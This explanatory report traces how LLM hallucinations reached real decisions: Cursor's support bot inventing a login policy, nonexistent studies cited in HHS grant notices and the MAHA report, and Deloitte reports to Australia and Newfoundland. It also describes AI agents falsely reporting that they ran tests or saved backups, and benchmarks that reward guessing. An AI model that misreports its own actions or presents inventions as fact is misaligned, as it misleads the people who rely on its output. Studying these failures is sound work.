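# Real-world incidents where AI hallucinations entered policy, software and trading decisions

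## What counts as a hallucination entering a decision?

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that produces text by predicting likely continuations. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs, and people use them to draft reports, write software, answer customers and summarise documents. Their output sometimes includes made-up studies, figures or company rules. Researchers call this hallucination, meaning content that a model presents as fact but that is invented or unsupported by its sources.

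A hallucination usually does little harm until someone acts on it, for example by citing an invented study in a policy document, installing software whose name the model invented, or cancelling a subscription over an invented rule. We count a hallucination as having entered a decision when a model produced the false content and someone then acted because of it. Both the source of the content and its effect on the decision need evidence, and it is easy to prove one and assume the other.

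Definitions of "hallucination" differ slightly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes hallucinations as "plausible but false statements". The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokerages, also includes misleading content, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). PYMNTS uses "hallucination" for errors such as a made-up citation or number, and calls an invented company policy a "confabulation". That distinction matters little for tracing decisions, because a customer given an invented policy and an official given an invented study are both relying on something that doesn't exist.

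### Why a model can cite something that does not exist

In pretraining, the first stage of training, an LLM learns to predict each next word in a huge body of text. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains that the model therefore produces plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts. Academic references are easy to continue because they list surnames, a year, a title in the field's vocabulary, a journal and page numbers in much the same order. A model can follow this pattern correctly with a combination of details that matches no publication.

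In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of the models searched the web. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek gave a thesis on algebraic methods, at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave one on learning and playing games, at MIT in 2007. All three titles suit the field, but the titles and years are all wrong.

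Kalai and his co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, argue that pretraining would lead to such errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved an early version of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The fullest version comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in Nature. It starts from a sorting task. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half random falsehoods, and sort them using only the probability that the model assigns to each. Anything above a threshold counts as valid and anything below it as an error. The share that ends up on the wrong side is the misclassification rate, and the theorem ties it to the errors in the model's own writing:

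error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid responses, |E| is the number of plausible but false ones, and the threshold is 1/|E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how often the model produces above-threshold responses and how often they occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

A birthday shows how the bound works. Suppose the training text never mentions one person's date of birth, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies half the examples, and the bound gives an error rate of at least 363/364. A related theorem covers sets of arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained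 model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. Country capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong.

This account doesn't fit references well. Authors, journals and universities all repeat the title of a published article, so few titles should appear only once, yet references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the puzzle and suggest that a neural network may simply store titles less reliably than a database. That is a reasonable guess, but the theory still explains errors about birthdays better than the invented citations that cause trouble in official documents.

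The second half of the argument concerns what happens after pretraining, when developers train the model further, partly to reduce errors, and track progress on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. If a question asks for a day of the year, a random guess has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. OpenAI gives an example from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Its o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate, but if each wrong answer lost a point, it would score −51 per hundred questions, against −4 for the newer one.

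The 2026 paper also tests the incentive on four leading models of late 2025. As a simple safeguard, each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy for all four models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer judging by accuracy alone would drop the safeguard. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the safeguard improved scores at every penalty they tried. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary scoring penalizes caution, but it does not measure how much of the hallucination in real use comes from scoring.

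None of this makes hallucination inevitable, despite the title of the 2023 paper. Its theorem applies to models that closely match their training text, and OpenAI points out that a model can decline to answer. Users' prompts can also contribute. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* separates errors caused by vague or misleading prompts from errors that originate in the model. For example, a user who asks for five studies proving a point may lead the model to invent some if fewer than five exist.

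### Four kinds of invention

The simplest kind is an invented source, such as a study, report or court ruling that nobody wrote. Examples include the three invented dissertations attributed to Kalai and the nonexistent studies cited in grant notices from the US Department of Health and Human Services.

Invented figures are harder to notice, because a false number can appear next to a genuine citation. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a regularly updated review of tools that extract data from medical papers, reports cases of LLMs making up participant numbers. It also describes models trained on randomised trials. When given papers that were not trials, these models supplied the details a trial would have contained.

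Models also invent names and identifiers. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. The chatbots answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", an investment fund and "Perfect Guard Group Buy"; one correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. The most damaging version of this error is inventing names for packages, the reusable pieces of software that developers install by name. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested whether models accept false names, which is slightly different from inventing them. It gave 57 models 200 made-up species names and told them that "NA" was an acceptable answer. The models treated the species as real in 33.6% of 11,399 answers, but rates ranged from 0.5% to 92% depending on the model, so the overall figure is a poor summary.

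The last kind is a false report of the model's own actions. It arises mostly with AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as running commands or sending payments. An agent may report that it ran the tests or saved a backup when it did neither. "All tests pass" is a likely sentence at the end of a coding session whether or not any tests ran. Checking such a report requires the system's own records, since outside sources such as library catalogues don't cover what the agent did.

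### What falls outside the definition

Disinformation requires a person who means to deceive. A forger who has a chatbot write a fake study knows it is fake, and the model has done what he asked. An ordinary software bug is a fault in code, such as an incorrect sum or a login that expires too early, and involves no invented claim.

When a model reports the opposite of what a real study found, that is a hallucination, because the source does not support the text. The same error by a person who misread the study is not a hallucination, but it looks identical on the page. A misdescribed real source is therefore much weaker evidence of AI than a source that does not exist.

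### The failure chain

A hallucination goes from invention to consequence in five steps: generation, acceptance, transfer, action and discovery. A small incident involving Cursor, an AI coding assistant from the startup Anysphere, went through all five in April 2025.

Cursor had started logging users out when they switched between devices. Those who wrote to customer support got an email from "Sam" saying that this was expected under a new login policy, as Goldman (2025) reported for Fortune in *A customer support AI went rogue*. eWeek quotes the email as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Sam was a bot, and there was no such policy. The bot's invention of it was the generation step. The incident involved a bug as well as a hallucination. The logouts were a real technical problem, which the company said it was investigating as a bug and which eWeek attributes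 to a security update. Of the four kinds of invention, the policy is closest to a made-up source, with the company as its supposed author.

Acceptance is the point at which a person or system treats the content as true. No human was involved in sending Sam's email, so customers were the first people in a position to doubt it. They had fair reasons to believe it, since it came through the company's own support channel under a human name and explained something that had really happened to them.

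Transfer is the spread of the content beyond its first recipient, and information about its origin tends to get lost. Customers posted about the rule on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Readers there saw it as news about Cursor's terms, with no sign that a bot had written it.

Customers then cancelled, but accounts differ on the order of events. In The Star's *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, customers complained about the policy, some cancelled, and some grew angrier on learning that a bot had made it up. Goldman places the reports of cancellations after the news that the policy was false had spread, and eWeek mentions only threats to cancel. The order matters because customers who left over the one-device rule acted on a hallucination, while those who left in disgust at an unlabelled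 bot acted on a true fact about the company. Both probably happened, and Goldman gives no count of either.

Cursor discovered the mistake quickly. Michael Truell, a co-founder, wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy." According to eWeek, the company apologised, refunded affected users and began labelling AI-generated support replies. Cursor had two advantages that few other organisations would have. It could say with certainty whether the rule existed, and angry customers gave it a strong reason to check.

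### Admitted, inferred and plausible cases

Few incidents are as well documented as Cursor's, so it helps to grade them by strength of evidence. In an admitted case, the responsible organisation has acknowledged that AI produced the false content. In an inferred case, the content is demonstrably false, but its AI origin is inferred from typical signs. In a merely plausible case, nobody has shown that AI produced the content, or nobody has shown that the content led to the decision.

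Truell admitted the Cursor error, calling the email an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* still says that the bot "allegedly" invented the policy, but his admission makes that qualifier unnecessary. The entry's use of "reportedly" for the cancellations is fairer, because his admission did not cover them.

The Air Canada case is better known but gets a lower grade, "plausible", as an LLM hallucination. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay Jake Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a full-fare ticket. PYMNTS lists this among chatbot hallucinations, but the ruling was about who was responsible for the chatbot's statements and did not depend on what kind of software produced them. An older, scripted chatbot would give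 the same wrong answer if an employee had typed it in.

A case counts as admitted only if there is an admission that mentions AI. An organisation that apologises for "errors" in its references has conceded that the references are false but has not explained how they got there.

When a journal's editor confirms that it never published an article, that rules out the innocent explanations, such as a misprinted volume number or a gap in an online index. The confirmation shows that the reference is false, but not that an AI produced it, since people were inventing references long before chatbots existed. The case counts as inferred if it also shows the typical signs of AI hallucination: real researchers credited with a paper they never wrote, or several nonexistent works in one list.

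Leftover chatbot markers are stronger evidence of origin. These are fragments copied along with a chatbot's text, such as a citation tag in the chatbot's own format or a web link containing its name. They show that someone used a chatbot in preparing the document, but not that the chatbot wrote the false passage, because the author may have used it only to find a link or tidy the prose. A marker inside the false reference itself is much stronger evidence that the chatbot produced the reference than a marker twenty pages away.

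Asking a chatbot the same question again is a poor test of whether it produced a fake, because it may give a different false answer each time. When Kalai and colleagues asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, they got three different wrong dates.

Logs are the best evidence because they can record the request, the model's answer and when someone copied it into a draft. They can also link the answer to the decision, which other kinds of evidence rarely do. But the organisation that made the mistake usually holds the logs, and outsiders seldom see them unless it publishes them, by choice or under a court order. Logs can also lower a grade if they show that a person typed the false reference before anyone used a chatbot on the draft.

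## How did nonexistent studies get into government policy?

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set new conditions for its teen pregnancy prevention grants and justified one of them with studies that appear not to exist. Organisations that had lost grants sued, and in August a federal judge blocked the conditions. The court papers are good evidence that the references are false, but weaker evidence of where they came from. They also give some reason to doubt that HHS's decision depended on the references.

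### The grant notices

Since 2010, Congress has funded the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program on condition that the money goes to "medically accurate and age appropriate" programmes. According to the *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, three quarters of the money (Tier 1) is for repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has already shown to work, and the rest (Tier 2) is for developing and testing new ones. For 2026, Congress provided $101 million, plus a separate $35 million for abstinence-only education.

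HHS published a notice for each tier on 23 June. *Replicating Effective Teen Pregnancy Prevention (TPP) Programs* (2026), the Tier 1 notice from HHS's Office of Population Affairs, offered up to $63.4 million for about 52 grants. Recipients would have to teach "sexual risk avoidance" and "body literacy", HHS's term for understanding how a healthy body works. Neither side in the lawsuit disputed that "sexual risk avoidance" meant abstinence only. Education Week (2026) reported that priority would go to applicants new to federal funding and to programmes stressing marriage before procreation.

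Three days later, HHS ended most of its existing teen pregnancy prevention grants, which had two years left. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Diverting $86M in Teen Pregnancy Prevention Funds* reports that HHS ended 53 of 67 grants, worth about $67 million. South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026) gives the value of the cancelled grants as nearly $70 million.

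The body literacy condition was hard to justify. Tier 1 money is for programmes with a record of success, yet HHS wrote in its notice that the country had almost no standards for teaching body literacy. The only formal ones it named were menstrual health standards adopted by Washington, D.C. in 2023. HHS needed evidence that this kind of teaching helps prevent pregnancy, and it put that evidence in the footnotes.

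HHS used footnotes to support three claims in the Tier 1 notice. For the claim that many young women know too little about their bodies to make informed decisions about sex, it cited papers by Kelli Hall and colleagues and by Chelsea Polis and Laurie Zabin. It cited Lisa Manhart and colleagues for the claim that body literacy education leads to healthier decisions. For the boldest claim, that girls who receive this education are "much more likely to remain abstinent", it cited H. M. Klaus and a review by I. Sinai and colleagues. The Tier 2 notice reused the Manhart and Sinai references. Two more articles, one on general health promotion and one on a pelvic health course, brought the total across both notices to seven.

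### The search for the seven articles

On 4 July a legal assistant working for the plaintiffs' lawyers tried to find all seven references. Kate Talmor, one of the lawyers, described the search in a sworn declaration filed with Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The assistant pasted each one into Google and found exact matches for two. For the other five, she checked the journal issue or online archive where the article should have been, and then the authors' publication lists.

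| Reference in the notices | What the assistant found |
|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues on unintended pregnancy, *American Journal of Public Health*, 2012 | Not in the cited issue or on Hall's CV |
| Polis and Zabin, "Missed Conception", *Contraception*, 2012 | Not in the cited issue; the pair wrote "Missed Conceptions or Misconceptions" for a different journal |
| Manhart and colleagues on overlapping sexual partners among adolescents, *American Journal of Public Health*, 2011 | Not in the cited issue; Manhart wrote about the same subject among adults for a different journal |
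| Klaus on abstinence and fertility awareness, Life Issues Institute, 2004 | Not in the institute's online library or among Hanna Klaus's listed papers |
| Sinai and colleagues, a review of fertility awareness methods, *Journal of Midwifery & Women's Health*, 2012 | Not in the cited issue |
| O'Donnell on defining health promotion, *American Journal of Health Promotion*, 2009 | Exact match |
| Hebert-Beirne and colleagues on a pelvic health course, *Journal of Pediatric and Adolescent Gynecology*, 2017 | Exact match |

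In a passage the judge quoted, Talmor concluded that two of the five articles appeared to be "completely made up". The other three had titles similar to those of papers in different journals. Based on her notes on each article, the two made-up ones appear to be Hall and Klaus.

The Hall reference is the easiest to rule out. HHS gave its page numbers as 1–8, but the printed articles in that issue start at page 388. The evidence on Klaus is weaker, because a small institute could easily have left a 2004 publication off its website. HHS could settle the point by producing a copy, if it has one. Talmor was acting for one side and relied partly on what her assistant told her, but anyone with access to the journals' indexes can repeat the search.

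Manhart's real article is about city-dwelling adults aged 18 to 39. HHS's reference has almost the same title but ends in "Among Adolescents", the group the grants are for. An LLM continuing a reference in a document about teenagers could easily make that substitution.

Checking whether the cited sources existed would have flagged all five references. The titles alone would have raised doubts about whether the sources supported the claims they were cited for. Manhart's subject has no obvious connection with lessons about how the body works. The Sinai article, going by its title, reviews how well fertility awareness methods work for avoiding pregnancy. People who use those methods are having sex, so a review of the methods could hardly show that girls remain abstinent. HHS nevertheless followed each of these two references with a sentence describing what the study supposedly showed.

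Judge Christopher Cooper called studies that do not exist or do not support the text "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not find that anyone at HHS had used AI, and he pointed to no log, chatbot marker or admission. Carelessness could explain shortening "Missed Conceptions or Misconceptions" to "Missed Conception" and naming the wrong journal, but it is a poor explanation for the Hall paper and a worse one for five bad references out of seven. The references also fit the usual pattern of AI-generated citations, which credit real researchers with papers that cannot be found. The AI origin is an inference from this evidence.

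The Office of Population Affairs missed the false references in whatever review it gave the notices. It planned to be stricter with its grantees, who would have to submit all their programme materials, including posters and scripts, for a medical accuracy review before using them. In the same notice, HHS wrote of its "commitment to gold standard science". The assistant, who did her search eleven days after publication, needed only a search engine, journal indexes and the authors' publication lists. She also had a reason to look, because her firm's clients wanted to overturn the policy.

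### What the judge decided

US courts can set aside a federal agency's action if it is "arbitrary and capricious", but not merely because it is unwise. Under the test the District Court applied, an agency fails if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or overlooks an important part of the problem. It also fails if its explanation contradicts the evidence before it, or is too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of opinion. An agency may change its policy, but it must acknowledge the change, give good reasons and consider the people who relied on the old policy.

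Courts also judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted, so its lawyers cannot fix a poor explanation by offering a better one in court. Invented citations are therefore a particular problem, because the agency cannot simply substitute real studies once somebody notices that the original ones don't exist.

On 19 August, *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS from implementing the new policy until Cooper makes a final ruling. To get this preliminary injunction, the plaintiffs had to show that they were likely to win, that they would otherwise suffer harm a later ruling could not repair, and that fairness and the public interest favoured them. Cooper therefore found the policy "likely arbitrary and capricious", a conclusion he could revise once he has the full record.

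The false citations take up a small part of his 61-page opinion. He gave several other grounds:

- HHS told grantees not to "normalize" sexual activity among minors but never defined the word. Hennepin County, in Minnesota, could only guess why it had lost its grant.
- HHS required an abstinence-only approach without addressing evidence that such teaching does not reduce teenage pregnancy. Congress had also funded abstinence programmes separately. Cooper compared this to Congress giving $100 million to college sports and $35 million to college bobsledding, only for an agency to spend the sports money on bobsledding too.
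- HHS had ended one grant partly because the curriculum did not mention a risk of later infertility from birth control, despite a large body of evidence against that risk.
- HHS cut the length of grants from five years to two and gave bonus points to applicants who had never held one, without acknowledging that it was reversing its earlier approach.

Even on body literacy, Cooper's ruling did not depend on the missing studies. He cited HHS's own statement that there were almost no standards, and a sworn statement from SIECUS, a sex education group among the plaintiffs, whose witness could find no existing programme that centred on body literacy and met the other conditions. The purpose of Tier 1 is to repeat proven programmes, which is impossible if nobody has run one of this kind. He would very probably have blocked the policy even if all seven references had been real. HealthDay's *Community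 Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026) gives the missing studies too much weight by summarising the ruling as though they were its main basis.

HHS mostly argued that the court should not hear the case. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) described the notices as invitations to apply for money, and so not final decisions that a court could review. HHS's lawyers also argued that the plaintiffs' injuries from the notices were speculative and that claims about the ended grants belonged in another court. On the merits, according to Cooper, they replied that a full discussion was "not possible in this emergency posture". At the hearing a government lawyer added that not every programme would have to cover abstinence or body literacy. Cooper answered that HHS had written the opposite in the notices. He mentions no defence of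 the citations when he goes through the government's arguments on the merits.

The injunction did not restore the canceled grants. Under the Tucker Act, claims based on contracts with the federal government generally go to a specialist court, the Court of Federal Claims, and judges disagree about whether grants like these are contracts. The three plaintiffs that had lost grants faced serious harm. King County, in Washington State, expected three years of research to go largely to waste. But Cooper was not sure enough of his power to hear their claims. His power to hear SIECUS's claim was clearer, because it had no grant and therefore no contract, but he did not think its losses were beyond repair.

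The plaintiffs asked on 2 September for an order to hold the money, and both sides had filed their arguments by 16 September, according to Georgetown Law's list of filings. On 25 September, NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026) reported that a decision on the ended grants was still pending. HHS had spent about $500,000 of the $101 million, with less than a week of the financial year left. Bridgercare, a nonprofit that had run sex education in 21 Montana counties, expected to lay off staff. Cooper had raised the missing studies in an opinion a month earlier. HHS did not respond to NPR.

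IBTimes UK reports that on 30 September, the last day of the financial year, HHS awarded the consulting firm Guidehouse a contract worth up to $86.1 million for adolescent social services. Hennepin County is challenging that award separately. Public records do not show that the money came from the cancelled grants, and HHS declined to comment because of the litigation.

### An earlier warning at the same department

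In May 2025, a commission under HHS Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had already cited invented studies in its Make America Healthy Again report on chronic disease in children. The administration presented the report as a "clear, evidence-based foundation" for action, according to The New York Times' *White House Health Report Included Fake Citations* (2025).

Reporters at NOTUS, a nonprofit news outlet, spent five days checking the 522 citations in the "Make America Healthy Again" report. They found dozens of broken links and several studies that did not exist, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.'s 'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Fake Studies*. The New York Times lists false references on drug advertising, mental illness and asthma medication. One of the supposed authors, Columbia University epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, said the errors made her concerned about the report's rigour.

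Some of these references were important to the report's argument. The commission wrote that advertising drugs directly to consumers had led doctors to prescribe more ADHD medication and antidepressants to children. It cited two studies as "broadly illustrative", but Undark could find neither study, as it reported in *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025). Readers therefore couldn't use them to check how strong the link was or which children it affected.

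The evidence of AI use is stronger here than for the grant notices. Some of the report's reference links contained "oaicite", a leftover ChatGPT citation marker, though that alone does not prove that ChatGPT invented the missing studies. The White House blamed "formatting issues". A formatting error can break a link or scramble a page number, but it cannot explain why a nonexistent paper was attributed to a Columbia professor. The White House's explanation did not mention AI, so the use of AI remains an inference.

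The administration then revised the report. Bioethics Today's *Citation Accuracy in the Make America Healthy Again Report (MAHA)* says that the revision removed all but one of the nonexistent studies. Some researchers also complained that the report cited their real papers for things they had not found. Deleting invented references does not correct those citations, and it can leave the claims that the invented references supported in the text with no evidence. Since people misread real papers too, the miscitations add little evidence that AI was used.

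The White House played down the errors, according to Science's *Officials downplay fake citations in high-profile report on children's health*. Officials had promoted the report as an example of "radical transparency". It was transparent in one sense, because the commission published a full list of references that outsiders could check. Journalists checked them after publication, but the commission could have done so beforehand. Thirteen months later, HHS published the grant notices with a list of references short enough to check in an afternoon.

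### South Africa and the EU's cybersecurity agency

Governments elsewhere have made similar mistakes. South Africa withdrew its draft national policy on AI in April 2026, after at least 6 of its 67 references were found to be fictitious. That is about 9% of the list, compared with 71% for the HHS notices. So many nonexistent works in one list support at least an inference that AI generated them. Withdrawing the whole draft was more thorough than deleting the bad references, because it let the government reconsider whatever those references had supported. Because the policy was still a draft, it was withdrawn before anyone had to comply with it.

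ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published a report in which 26 of 492 footnotes (about 5%) were wrong. This count alone makes an AI origin no more than plausible, because a footnote can be wrong if the source never existed, but also if someone mistyped an address or a web page moved. A stronger conclusion would require knowing how many of the 26 sources never existed, or a statement from ENISA about how it prepared the footnotes. ENISA reports also do not bind anyone the way a grant condition does, so a bad footnote could affect a decision only if someone else relied on the claim attached to it.

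At these rates, most references in a list are sound, so a reviewer who checks a few may well find nothing wrong. HHS didn't have that excuse with the Tier 1 notice, because five of its six articles were missing and anyone who looked up two would have found a problem.

### Did the citations shape the policies?

The order of events suggests that HHS made its decision before it had studies to support it. In July 2025 the department issued a policy notice telling grantees not to normalise sexual activity among minors and to let parents withdraw their children from lessons. Judge Howell, of the same court as Cooper, struck that notice down in October 2025, but the 2026 notices revived many of its demands. When Cooper asked about the change, a government lawyer said the agency had shifted "because of the incoming administration" and did not credit any new research.

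The grant cancellations have even less to do with the footnotes. HHS told grantees that their lessons normalised sexual activity and were unsuitable for the age group, and that its priorities had changed. It objected to particular role-plays and discussions in their courses. Those reasons may be bad, as Cooper thought likely, but they do not depend on Hall, Klaus or any of the other missing papers, so it would be wrong to blame the cancellations on a hallucination.

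Body literacy is less clear-cut, because the published notices don't show whether the citations influenced the decision to require it. The 2025 notice mentioned it only in passing, and HHS made it a requirement for every grantee in 2026. One of Howell's objections to the earlier notice was that it "entirely lack[ed] reasoned explanation and justification", and the next version included footnotes. HHS may well have already settled on body literacy before someone looked for research to support it, perhaps with a chatbot. If so, the citations did not influence the decision. But an official may instead have read a confidently worded summary of nonexistent studies, believed that body literacy kept girls abstinent, and made it compulsory for that reason.

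Invented support can still do damage after the decision. Without the footnotes, readers of the notice would have seen a new requirement, an admission that hardly any standards existed for it, and no evidence that it worked. The references made the lack of evidence harder to see. Applicants also had to take the requirement seriously, whatever they thought of the research. After HHS ended King County's old grant, the county applied for a Tier 2 grant on 18 July. It proposed a new abstinence-only programme and tried to comply with the notice as best it could. The county was responding to the conditions attached to the money, and there is no sign that the cited studies persuaded it.

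In the HHS case, the AI origin of the references is therefore graded as inferred, and their influence on the policy as only plausible. The full administrative record, which courts normally examine before a final ruling in such cases, could change the second grade. If drafts already required body literacy before the footnotes appeared, the better explanation would be that the references were added to support a decision already made. A memo recommending the requirement because of the Klaus or Sinai paper would show that officials had acted on research that did not exist.

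The Make America Healthy Again report is different because it was meant to guide later policy, so its citations had more chance to influence future decisions. To prove that they did, someone would have to find a later rule or budget that relied on one of the nonexistent studies, or on a claim that had no other support. The same test applies to ENISA's readers. South Africa withdrew its policy before it could take effect, but officials may have chosen some of its proposals because of works that do not exist. If those proposals return in a new draft with different references, the nonexistent works were probably not the reason for them.

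## How did fabricated material reach governments through consultants?

HHS wrote its own grant notices, but when a government hires a consultancy, each can assume that the other has checked the references. In 2025 Deloitte, one of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms, gave governments in Australia and Canada reports that cited nonexistent research. Deloitte has acknowledged using AI on the references in both, so both count as admitted cases.

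### An audit of Australia's welfare penalties

Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, software automatically penalises people on unemployment benefits, for example by pausing their payments. The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) reports nearly 350,000 suspensions in the first quarter of 2025. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to check whether the system was working as intended, partly by comparing its code with the law. The contract was worth about A$440,000.

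Deloitte delivered its 237-page final report on 4 July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford that he had never heard of. In the Associated Press' *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, he said the book was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret". He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media.

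The Australian Financial Review raised the first suspect references with the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on 22 August, according to emails the department later released. Crawford had confirmed that two books attributed to her did not exist. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist, and one by Terry Carney had the wrong title.

Five days later the newspaper sent evidence that Deloitte had also invented a quotation from the judge in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on "robodebt", an earlier automated scheme that had raised unlawful welfare debts. Deloitte misspelt her name and attributed the quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order that has no such paragraphs. The case number it gave in three places belongs to an unrelated migration case. In the invented passage, the judge required officials to be satisfied on the evidence that a debt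 was owed, which a judge could plausibly have said about robodebt. Rudge considered this more serious than the false references, because the government was relying on the report to check whether it was obeying the law.

The department then checked the footnotes one by one. It could not find papers on software planning, transparency and Swedish welfare, or an overview of the compliance framework attributed to one of its predecessors. It also noted that several consecutive sections cited from the Social Security (Administration) Act did not exist. Some entries marked "unable to find" may still be real, because the department marked one 2025 Act as accurate in its first list of footnotes and as unfindable in its second.

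### The tool Deloitte disclosed and the tools that caused the errors

The department published Deloitte's corrected edition on 3 October. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) reported that the edition included a new passage disclosing the use of a set of tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Rudge called this a confession and argued that nobody could trust the recommendations because an AI had done the core analysis.

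However, the disclosure was about a different use of AI, the GPT-4o tools that helped to analyse the system's code, which the employment department had agreed to in advance. Deloitte had explained the errors a month earlier in a letter that the Department of Finance has since released. Shortly before delivering its work, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI platform, for two publishing tasks: to shorten a summary of the Amato case, and to "complete and format" the citations using the source list, the draft citations and a style guide.

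Using an LLM to complete citations is risky because it can fill any gap with a plausible invention. Deloitte confirmed that the tools had introduced errors into the citations. It was less explicit about the invented quotation, saying only that it had put the case summary through AI.

Two web addresses in the footnotes end in fragments such as "dewr.gov.au+2", which resemble the source labels in ChatGPT's answers from web searches. If they are such labels, someone also used a chatbot to find sources or links, not just to tidy a finished list.

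Deloitte told the finance department that it had informed its client of the cause. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, disputed this in a letter dated 8 September, which the department has also released. She wrote that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references but had never attributed them to AI. In its letter accompanying the corrected edition, Deloitte describes the new passage as a record of the agreed code-analysis tools and does not mention ChatGPT or MyAssist.

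### How much Deloitte repaid

Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment, A$97,587.11 including tax. Her reasons were that the report had not met professional standards and that Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. The finance department gave the Senate the same figure, which CFO Dive converts to about US$63,000. The instalment was roughly 22% of the fee.

Some reports greatly overstate the refund because they confuse it with the whole fee. The Associated Press correctly reported that the full A$440,000 fee was worth US$290,000. *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*, published later by the Canadian news outlet The Independent, gave US$290,000 as the amount refunded.

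In October 2025 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) said the new edition contained a few corrections to references and footnotes, although Deloitte had also rewritten the Amato summary in the main text. Another corrected edition replaced it on 3 February 2026, according to the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

By December 2025 the partner responsible was leaving Deloitte, according to an Australian Financial Review article reposted as Media Dragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). The finance department had written to every federal agency that had hired the firm in the past year, asking about the quality of its work. Officials said they could seek more money if Deloitte had breached the supplier code of conduct.

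### Newfoundland and Labrador's health plan

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte about C$1.6 million for a plan to deal with its shortage of nurses and doctors. The government published the 526-page Health Human Resources Plan in May 2025. In November, Justin Brake of The Independent reported that the plan contained at least four citations to research that did not exist or appeared not to exist.

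Two of them supported claims about money. Deloitte wrote that retention incentives cost less than recruiting and training new staff, and cited a study of a rural nursing programme. Martha MacLeod, who was named as an author, told Brake that her team never did a cost-effectiveness analysis and never had the financial data for one. Deloitte also wrote that local recruitment is usually the most cost-effective strategy. Gail Tomblin Murphy, who was named as an author on the study cited for that claim, said the paper "does not exist" and that she had worked with only three of her six listed co-authors.

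A third citation was for the uncontroversial claim that the pandemic had increased respiratory therapists' workload and stress. The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report* reported that the society that owns the journal confirmed it had never published the cited article.

In the same article, Deloitte said that it had "selectively" used AI to support "a small number of research citations" and had not used it to write the report. This account is less detailed than the one in Australia, where the firm named the tools and the tasks. It is unclear from the statement whether someone asked a chatbot for studies to back up a finished sentence or gave it real references to format. In the first case, the claim would have come before any evidence for it.

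The contract dated from 2023 and contained nothing about AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026). In March 2026 the province was still "reviewing options related to compensation". It had already changed its tender documents, first on 2 December 2025, ten days after Brake's story, and again on 15 January. The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* describes the new terms:

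- Bidders must declare every intended or potential use of AI in the work.
- The province can assess AI-related risks before or after it awards the contract.
- Suppliers must restrict or switch off AI features if the province asks.

Barry Petten, the minister responsible for procurement, said the province could also refuse a proposed use of AI and audit what a supplier did with it.

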